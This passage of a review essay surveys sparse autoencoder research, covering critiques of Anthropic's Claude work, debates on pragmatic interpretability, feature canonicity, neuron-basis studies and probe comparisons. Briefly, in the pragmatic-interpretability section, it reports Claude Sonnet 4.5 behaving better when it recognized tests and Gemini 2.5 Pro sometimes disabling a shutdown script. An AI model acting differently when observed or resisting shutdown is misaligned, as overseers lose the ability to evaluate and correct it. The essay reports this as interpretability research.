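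The pattern of hits and misses is more informative than the score. When Casper made the predictions, he pointed out that earlier interpretability papers had already done things like the first three. Most of the other seven required SAEs to do something useful at least as well as existing techniques, which Anthropic had not tried to show.

### The charge of safety washing

Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments and interesting insights" but objected that it relied on cherry-picked examples and what he called streetlight demos, in which researchers look where they already know they will find something. He argued that such examples are useful for science but do not show that SAEs can help engineers find and fix faults in a model better than other tools.

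He also thought Anthropic had oversold the results. One of his examples was the paper's statement that "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". He called such claims motte-and-bailey claims, because readers will take them in a bold sense while Anthropic can retreat to a modest one. Readers could take this statement to mean that an SAE makes a large model interpretable, which nobody had shown, when the modest sense is only that some features are interpretable, which is true.

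Casper said the paper omitted earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which a unit seems to have a clear meaning only because of the text researchers used to examine it. He added that peer reviewers would normally catch such omissions, but that Anthropic did not submit its interpretability work for peer review.

He also wrote that Anthropic and its employees promoted each new paper in much the same way, and that the *Times* article seemed timed to accompany this one. He was starting to wonder whether "safety washing" explained the research better than practical safety work did. By this he meant using the language of safety to "score points in social media, news, and government". He believed the publicity had already helped cause misreadings, including a claim in a policy memo that researchers had solved the black-box problem.

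The criticism of the evidence is stronger than the suspicion about motives. A team that sincerely expected basic science to pay off for safety might well have published and promoted the same examples in the same way. Templeton and colleagues also wrote in their paper that they had not shown the features to be useful for safety, which counts against the charge of safety washing. But far fewer people read the limitations section of a long technical paper than read a newspaper article or try a demo like Golden Gate Claude.

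### What the replies changed

One reader objected that Casper had blamed Anthropic for other people's exaggerations. Olah had told the *Times* that many challenges remained, and the team had admitted in the paper that it could not tell whether its measurements captured what it cared about. Casper called these points "helpful and basically fair", and agreed that Olah and his colleagues had described the remaining work well. He still thought that sweeping claims had helped to create the misunderstanding, and suggested that researchers write defensively to keep others from misusing their words. He conceded that this was an annoying request and might not be worth it.

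Another reader asked why the steering experiments did not count as a practical task, since steering with features that nobody had to label might avoid some of the problems with training on human feedback. Casper answered that the experiments were good, and were why he had marked the third prediction as met, but that they had two weaknesses. The researchers had not decided in advance which changes to try to make, such as the factual edits that other teams had already tried on language models. They also had not compared SAEs with the many other ways of changing a model's behavior. He acknowledged that a fair comparison would be hard to design, because an SAE takes a lot of compute to train and very little to use.

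Casper was not quite right that there was no comparison, because Anthropic did run a small test of steering vectors. But the test covered only cases where features had already worked, so it had the first weakness he described.

Another reader was content for Anthropic to show first that the method scaled, but would side more with Casper if the company made no significant progress within a year on testing how robust its approach was. Anthropic published its study of steering's side effects that October, but the larger comparison that Casper wanted came from outside the company, with *AxBench* in January 2025.

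### A bet on the remaining predictions

Mowshowitz turned Casper's list into a prediction market, where people bet on whether something will happen. The Manifold market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, would resolve yes if there was public evidence, within about a year of the paper, that researchers had achieved at least eight of them on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. In a snapshot from before the market resolved, the probability was 16%. When the year was up, Mowshowitz presumed the answer was no and invited anyone who disagreed to make a case. The market resolved no on June 2, 2025.

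This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it may seem. The Claude paper had already met three predictions, so the market could resolve yes only if researchers achieved five of the remaining seven. Casper had given none of those seven more than a 25% chance of appearing in the paper, and he had said that two of them, the fourth and fifth, would not really be interpretability. The market would have resolved no even if researchers had achieved four of the seven. It also had only 18 traders, who bet play money.

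### One tool among several

Nanda had once hoped that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, would achieve its ambitious goal of fully reverse-engineering AI models. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He thought that identifying most of the concepts a model was using, most of the time, could still help a great deal when used alongside other safety methods.

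His team developed this position in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. Their main aim is to help make the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities, go well. They recommend that researchers choose a goal that would help with this, find a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models, and try the simplest methods first.

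Their leading example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, in which the measured rate of misbehavior had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. Subtracting this vector from the model's activations raised the rate of misbehavior to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, although Nanda's team would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make such an abstract concept easier to steer.

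Nanda's team pointed out a possible flaw in the example. The vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehavior, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the behavior it seemed to reveal. They did not think this had happened.

They drew a similar lesson from their own work on SAEs. For months they had tried to lower the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, without knowing what a lower error would let them do. Perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but they thought it unrealistic, and nobody could say how much error was acceptable. Looking back, they thought SAEs had passed a basic test when researchers scaled them up to leading models and "nothing broke." But they felt they had learned little in the first half of 2024 about whether SAEs could provide a readable version of any activation.

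Researchers learned more once they tested SAEs on practical tasks. SAEs mostly did poorly in experiments on detecting concepts and removing knowledge, but they had helped researchers discover things they had not been looking for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a person or place. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda said that SAEs were "actually pretty great" for coming up with hypotheses about what happens inside a model, but that they did worse than steering vectors and linear probes when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. His team gave SAEs a lower priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them, though it did not conclude that they were useless.

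The team's preference for simple methods extends to ones that, unlike SAEs, do not look inside the model. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, they began by reading the reasoning it had written out. Its reasoning seemed confused about whether to finish its math problems or allow the shutdown. When they specified in the prompt that shutting down took absolute priority, Gemini always allowed the shutdown.

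A proxy task can still measure understanding. In one experiment that Nanda's team admired, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others to identify it. The team said they were still excited about SAE research aimed at problems like this. They did not want people to stop trying to fully reverse-engineer models, but they thought such work should also have to show results on tasks. They also thought most people joining the field would do more good on other work.

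### Objections to the pragmatic view

Several critics thought this approach would discourage important discoveries. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked in the comments on the post how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for, especially if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Rohin Shah, also of Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work.

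David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, made a similar argument in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) with a story about Venetian glass. Craftsmen on Murano made spectacles, which were very useful. In 1609 Galileo ground lenses from their glass for a telescope, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the telescope could spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives people a similar chance to learn what thinking is.

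A reader pointed out that Galileo had been struggling with the great scientific questions of his time and was not just idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the story to say that Galileo's curiosity was productive because he already had a theory in mind that the moons could support. Nanda's team recommends something similar. They suggest exploring freely for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that confirms the finding. The disagreement is mostly about how long to wait before looking for that confirmation. The team admitted that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and that its own members disagreed about how much of it to do. They expected researchers to do plenty of it anyway, because they enjoy it.

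The best example Nanda's team gave also only partly fits their advice. They wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Lindsey's team usually starts with an interesting question and tries many tools until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful during the research. Nanda's team thought this approach worked because Lindsey's group was unusually good at exploring, and doubted that most researchers should copy it.

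Leo Gao, lead author of OpenAI's 2024 paper on SAEs, gave the fullest defense of the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that people who fix a model without knowing why the fix works cannot tell when it will fail. He compared them to someone who repairs software by switching settings until the problem goes away. Because AGI will probably look very different from current models, he preferred knowledge that would still apply to it.

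Gao also denied that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values that their explanations predict and see how much worse the model performs, as his own team had done with GPT-2 small. He wrote that every existing method scores zero on the strictest such tests. He concluded that the field had plenty of room to measure progress, but a score of zero also means that even the best SAEs are far from a full explanation. A commenter replied that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that causes are harder to find because networks compensate when researchers remove a part.

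*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 post, raises a different problem, which is that interpretability methods require extra effort yet have to compete with methods that don't use the model's internals. If researchers keep only the methods that perform best, they may discard work that taught them something in favor of work that didn't. This risk is real when a benchmark score is the only test, but smaller for tasks such as finding a hidden goal, where researchers are trying to measure how well they understand the model.

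Jacob Steinhardt, another AI safety researcher, looked for a position between Nanda's and Gao's. His *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposed training AI assistants to interpret other models. One such system compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, then uses only that list to answer questions about the model's behavior. The list resembles an SAE's sparse code, but Steinhardt values sparse features because people can inspect them, whereas Olah valued them as a solution to superposition.

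### Where the views part

People with these views have worked together. Sharkey and colleagues' January 2025 survey of open problems lists Casper, Nanda, Bau and several Anthropic researchers among its authors. People in all three groups accept that SAEs can run on very large models and that they miss a lot.

The three views differ on whether an SAE's features match the units that the model uses. Olah's claim of progress on superposition depends on such a match, whereas Nanda and Steinhardt could find a feature useful even if it were only a convenient description. Casper and Nanda's main test of the method is whether features beat simpler methods on tasks that researchers choose in advance, while Gao would accept slower returns from work that leads to deeper understanding.

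The remaining disagreements are more about the field than the method. Anthropic's defenders welcomed the excitement that striking examples created, while Casper worried about what that excitement would lead people to believe. What drew researchers and money to SAEs therefore matters. It is also unclear whether so many people outside the large laboratories were right to follow them into SAE research, given what anyone could have known in 2024.

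## Do the features match the units the model itself uses?

The Golden Gate Bridge feature might be one of the units Claude computes with, or it might be a convenient summary produced by the SAE's training objective. If features are the model's own units, larger SAEs should find more of them and gradually approach a full account of the model. If features are products of the training objective, larger SAEs will describe the model in more detail but won't necessarily explain better how it works.

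In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a list of the model's own units would have to be unique (no other list would do equally well), complete, and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The team included Lee Sharkey, Joseph Bloom and Neel Nanda, who had all worked on SAEs for years or were still doing so.

### Different starting points, different features

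An SAE's weights start out as random numbers. If there is one correct list of features, those numbers shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights.

The researchers then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, using an algorithm that makes the pairs as similar as possible on average. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that partner, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular. Only 42% of the features qualified. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Meta's Llama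 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in another SAE responded to fragments of longer words.

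A defender of SAEs could reply that a model may have far more units than an SAE has room for. Two SAEs could then leave out different rare concepts, and the features they found could all still be real. This would explain why larger SAEs, which include more rare concepts, overlapped less, and why the features that were active least often tended to be unshared. It doesn't explain why a significant number of unshared features were active more often than features that all nine SAEs had found.

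SAEs that used TopK, OpenAI's method, differed more from one another than SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, the method Anthropic used on Claude. Earlier studies of GPT-2, using smaller SAEs with a penalty, had found that more than 90% of features were shared. The 30% figure may therefore be too low for Claude, although Anthropic's SAEs were much larger than any in these tests, which should reduce the overlap. Paulo and Belrose concluded that features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations, not a universal list.

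### What a larger SAE adds

Leask and colleagues added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones to find out what changes as SAEs grow. They worked mostly with eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 small. If adding a feature lowered the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the feature carried information that the SAE had missed; if the error rose, the SAE was now representing the same thing twice.

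They found features of both kinds. Some features in the larger SAEs carried new information, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete, as the missing London boroughs had suggested for Claude. This would be expected if larger SAEs were approaching a full list. The duplicates are harder to reconcile with this view. Some were finer versions of a single feature in the smaller SAE, but others resembled several of its features at once, as if the larger SAE had merged them.

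The sparsity penalty can favor such mergers. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes with six perpendicular directions. An SAE with six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while an SAE with nine can have one feature for every combination. If blue and square each have a strength of 1, the first description has a total activation of 2. The merged feature points diagonally between the two directions, so it needs an activation of only √2 (about 1.41), which makes the penalty smaller. The larger SAE has a lower loss, but its features no longer show that the model represents color and shape separately.

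The team looked for mergers in real SAEs by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke many features into readable parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts were often similar to features in smaller SAEs.

This doesn't prove that GPT-2 has no unit for Einstein. Related concepts tend to have similar directions, as Anthropic found around the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so a genuine Einstein direction would probably overlap with the one for scientists. The second SAE also has its own sparsity objective, which might produce parts that the model doesn't use. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist. They thought simply training larger SAEs was unlikely to find them, and advised researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

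Completeness is even further off for researchers who want to trace a computation through a model. OpenAI's SAE, applied at a single layer, had reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best SAEs of the time typically did at least that much damage. He pointed out that studying how features interact requires SAEs at several layers at once, which could make the loss worse. Leo Gao, of the OpenAI team, broadly agreed.

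### Features that miss obvious cases

Splitting is more than a minor problem because general features often become unreliable as the SAE adds more specific ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues showed this in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They looked in Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 for features that track the first letter of a word, which is easy to check because the right answer is indisputable. One feature was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead.

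Gemma still represented the fact that "short" begins with S. The researchers used a linear probe to find a direction for "starts with S", and the "short" feature pointed slightly along it. This feature was so strongly active that it supplied about as much of that direction as the general feature normally would. Deleting the "short" feature made Gemma worse at naming the first letter, but deleting only the part that lay outside the probe's direction made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that the specific feature had absorbed the general one.

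The sparsity penalty causes this. Because "short" begins with S, a general "starts with S" feature and a specific "short" feature would both have to be active on it. If the "short" feature represents both facts, the general feature can stay off and the reconstruction is just as good. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data built from four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned a general feature that switched off whenever the specific concept was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setup.

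They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Anthropic's August 2024 *Circuits Updates* described a similar failure, in which a "flower" feature might activate on a description of one kind of flower but not another. A deception feature with the same defect could be inactive in just the cases a safety team cared about.

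Absorption is the clearest evidence of a mismatch between features and the model's own units. In the other tests, nobody knew the right features, but in this one the researchers had identified a direction that Gemma uses, and the SAE feature with the matching label did not follow it. But the training objective causes this problem, so a different objective might avoid it. Models could have units of their own even if current SAEs fail to isolate them.

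### Readable features from random networks

Much of the enthusiasm in 2024 came from how easily people could read the features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether readable features show that a model has learned something. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights, then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described each feature from text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether other examples had the right tokens marked.

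In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits Anthropic's 2023 finding that random weights made a one-layer model's features much harder to interpret. As a control, the team fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore depended on real text, but not necessarily on a trained model.

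One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, because any particular word is rare, and a random network preserves this structure. Random networks might also add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues found some support for both ideas in small simulations, but did not determine which mattered more.

The features themselves differed, however. Those from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, at every depth. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for more abstract concepts would. A random network seems unlikely to produce anything like Claude's feature for errors in code. The team also cited a study of models trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

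The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still cites it by that title. The new title limits the claim to the metrics, and Heap and colleagues now say explicitly that SAEs may still capture what trained models learn. Their results weaken the evidence from the automatic scores that Anthropic reported for Claude's features, but not from the steering experiments, because no change to a random network's activations would make it write coherently about a bridge.

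### The case for studying neurons directly

Researchers turned to SAEs because they believed neurons were too tangled to study individually. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this belief rested on a few misread examples. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and previously studied individual neurons at OpenAI.

The most famous example is a neuron in an older vision model, InceptionV1, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found another example, in which a car feature seemed to be spread over a set of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that the network was storing the car feature in this combination so that later layers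 could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later layer uses the combination, and that he knows of no other published case.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with design improvements meant to help deep networks learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he judged that 99% to 100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. If networks mix concepts together because they have too few neurons, smaller versions should have been harder to interpret, but he found versions across a 300-fold range of sizes broadly interpretable. A small network had one neuron for cars in general, and a larger one had several for particular kinds of car.

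For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He argues that many apparent oddities are natural extensions of the main job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

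Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and how far one looks into weak activations. Critics had raised the same difficulty about Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature. But Cammarata's proposal avoids the problem of random starts, because a trained model has only one set of neurons, and finding them doesn't require training a second network.

Even if a model's neurons were readable, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. *Superposition Is Not "Just" Neuron Polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) had already argued that superposition and polysemanticity are separate ideas. A network could have polysemantic neurons without superposition if, for instance, it stored concepts in perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. It could also have superposition without polysemantic neurons. Anthropic and OpenAI trained their SAEs on the residual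 stream, to which each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector. A large model has far more neurons than its stream has dimensions, so these vectors must overlap, even if each neuron has a clear function.

### Goodfire's measurements

In November, Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. When the team kept the most active 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

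They also traced what activated each neuron and which later parts of the model used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

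Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their case is strongest for a neuron's most extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, which account for most of its effect on the model.

Other groups had reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model performs a task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

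One of their examples shows why earlier researchers might have reached a different view. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on a question about password cracking and on another about the Gospels, so it looks polysemantic. In both cases it promotes the word "John", first for the program John the Ripper and then for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the text that activates the neuron didn't mention John.

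### Objections to the essay

Several researchers thought Cammarata had claimed too much. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reported, and Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far. Potts's complaint is weaker now that Goodfire has published measurements, but they don't address Hilton's point, because someone could understand most neurons individually and still not know how they work together.

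Goodfire had also measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, counting how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
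| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. Anthropic's SAEs described a layer of Claude with fewer than 300 active features, though they left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Tracing a single prediction through neurons would mean examining a large number of them.

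inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% left out a set of neurons that is active on every token. With those included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all of them together. These corrections make the model look less sparse, but most of its active neurons are still dispensable on any given token. They also don't bear on the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

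*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argued that an explanation should be judged by how well it works on unfamiliar inputs, and proposed testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers most need to understand a model in situations like these, where a description that fits ordinary text may not hold.

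### Did Anthropic's comparison get neurons wrong?

In 2024 Anthropic found that randomly chosen features of Claude were significantly easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. This seems to contradict Goodfire's results because the two companies measured different things. Anthropic's describe-and-predict method looked only at which text activates a unit. Goodfire's agents could run experiments, and the team focused on strong activations and on what each neuron does inside the model. A neuron like the one for "John" would do badly on Anthropic's test and well on Goodfire's.

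Anthropic also compared features with neurons, while Goodfire's main figures are for neurons alone. Features might still score higher than neurons if agents studied both the same way. The models differ too, and nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Claude 3 Sonnet's neurons are as readable as Qwen's.

Neurons have the advantage of definitely being part of the model, whereas an SAE's features are inferred from the model's activations. But a single neuron isn't necessarily a complete unit of meaning. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represented related concepts. The units that matter for a fact may therefore be groups of neurons, which researchers would still need a way to find.

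## Do the features beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

Features could be useful even if they are not a model's own units. But SAEs take much more compute to train than probes or steering vectors, so they need to do something those methods cannot. In tests of detecting a concept chosen in advance, SAEs have mostly done worse than simpler methods. There is less evidence on whether they help people discover unexpected problems, and the results are more mixed.

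### A comparison using very few examples

In Anthropic's small comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, features usually steered the model better than vectors built from one or two examples. Templeton and colleagues also treated those vectors as linear probes, but could not interpret any of them from the text that activated each one most.

This is weak evidence about probes built from more examples, which could work much better. Suppose the concept adds a vector of length 1 to the difference between two activations, and everything else that differs adds a vector of length 5 in a random direction. A probe built from one such pair has a cosine similarity of about 1/√(1 + 25), or 0.20, with the concept's true direction. Averaging over 100 pairs shrinks the irrelevant part to about 5/√100 = 0.5 and raises the similarity to about 1/√(1 + 0.25), or 0.89.

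The SAE had already learned its directions from a huge number of activations, so one prompt could be enough to find a suitable feature. This helps when examples are scarce, but AxBench later showed that researchers can train a direction on more examples with few resources.

Anthropic's test also didn't measure how accurately the probes detected a concept, though researchers usually build probes for detection. The team said it "remains to be seen" whether the advantage they found would matter in practice.

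### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a more demanding comparison in March 2025. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. They used the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2.

Their 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from a safety benchmark with harmless ones from a general collection of instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) to some of the harmful requests. They also put harmful-sounding text inside innocent requests, such as asking the model to count the words in that text. The final test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new innocent requests, such as asking the model to repeat a text in capital letters.

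The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on this final test. A linear probe can use anything that separates its training examples, including accidental differences in wording. A detector limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on such differences.

The linear probe was almost perfect. The team scored each method by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the final test. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training prompts well. A detector using about 20 features fit them well and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks.

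The SAEs had not been trained on the model's own conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, which let a probe use all the features at once. These probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the final test. The SAEs had therefore lost information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts.

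The SAE did help the team find a flaw in their data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Removing them probably helped the linear probe too, so the scores don't fully reflect what the SAE contributed.

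Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, doubted that the experiment tested how well SAEs decompose a model's activations. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, a detector using a few features might not generalize much better than an ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues had also become less sure that it should generalize better, since "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts. The DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that detecting harmful intent is an important task, and that such a large gap meant the SAE had failed to find the right concept, whatever the reason. Their reply is a fair objection to using SAEs as detectors, but it doesn't show that SAE features misdescribe the model.

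### Why a linear probe has the advantage

Suppose a detector adds up several features, giving feature *i*, which has the bias b_i, the weight w_i. On text where all of them are active, it turns the model's activation **x** into:

Σ w_i (**e**_i · **x** + b_i) = (Σ w_i **e**_i) · **x** + constant

A linear classifier on chosen SAE features is itself a linear probe, but its direction has to be a combination of those features' encoder directions **e**_i. An ordinary probe can use any direction, and training fits that direction to separate the labeled examples. SAE training uses no labels and fits the encoder directions to reconstruct activations of every kind.

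Unlike a linear probe, a feature can use its bias to filter out interference, as the French feature did in the Golden Gate Bridge example. The probe should still usually perform better when there are plenty of good labels. An SAE is most likely to beat it when the labels are few or unreliable, or when the test data differs from the training data.

### Testing 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features had an advantage under those conditions. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically implied another. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation on the last token of each text, chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a classifier to those features. They compared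 this classifier with five standard methods trained directly on the model's activations, including logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear probe.

Anyone who tries enough SAEs will find one that beats the baselines on a particular test by luck. To avoid this, the researchers simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and only then sees the test score. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. When there was plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

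The team then reduced the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes still gave no meaningful improvement on average. In one further test, they mislabeled up to half the training examples, and in another they changed the test texts, for example by translating them. Validation data would have been a poor guide in these two tests, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both.

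In one of the translated tasks, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French texts, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Anthropic had chosen for its simplicity, did not have this problem.

Marks thought a fairer test would use people's understanding of the features to decide which ones a detector should rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this, using OpenAI's o1 model to rank features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Removing the less relevant features raised the score on two of the altered datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, but reversed only a small part of the decline caused by altering the texts.

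The researchers had been more optimistic at first. An early post about the project, *SAE Probing*, had the subtitle "What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They were especially excited about finding errors in datasets. A feature for ungrammatical text had led them to sentences wrongly labeled as grammatical in CoLA, an established test of grammar. When they had three language models vote on 1,000 CoLA sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels.

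They later found that logistic regression could reveal the same labeling errors. The SAE feature still classified the mislabeled sentences much more accurately than logistic regression did, probably because a single feature has less opportunity to learn the mistakes in its training labels.

A weak baseline may also explain an earlier success at Anthropic. In October 2024, its researchers reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting misuse related to biology. The SAE probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while the ordinary probes used the highest value of each residual stream dimension. This puts the ordinary probes at a disadvantage, because those dimensions have no special meaning.

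Kantamneni and colleagues built a probe that learns which tokens matter:

score = Σ a_t (**x**_t · **v**)

Here **x**_t is the activation at token *t*, and **v** is the direction that detects the concept. The weights a_t add up to 1, and the probe learns a second direction that sets each token's weight.

| SAE probe | Baseline | Share of datasets on which the SAE won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
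| Highest activation in the text | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two approaches | Better of last-token and weighted-token probes | 8.7% |

Kantamneni and colleagues could not test Anthropic's private dataset, so it may be one of the few on which SAEs outperform the baselines. They also found no statistically significant improvement in detection across eight SAE designs released over two years. They acknowledged that further tuning might help SAE probes, but thought researchers should put equal effort into tuning the baselines.

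SAE features had also trailed simpler methods at detection and steering in AxBench, and Smith and colleagues cited work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deceptive behavior better than SAE probes. A linear probe is the better first choice for a known concept with usable labels.

### Looking for the unexpected

Researchers can only train a probe for a concept they have thought of. Templeton and colleagues gave the example of a model trained to play Othello. Researchers first looked for directions representing whether a square held a black or a white piece, but the model actually represented whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was. An SAE does not start from such an assumption, though researchers corrected this mistake without using an SAE.

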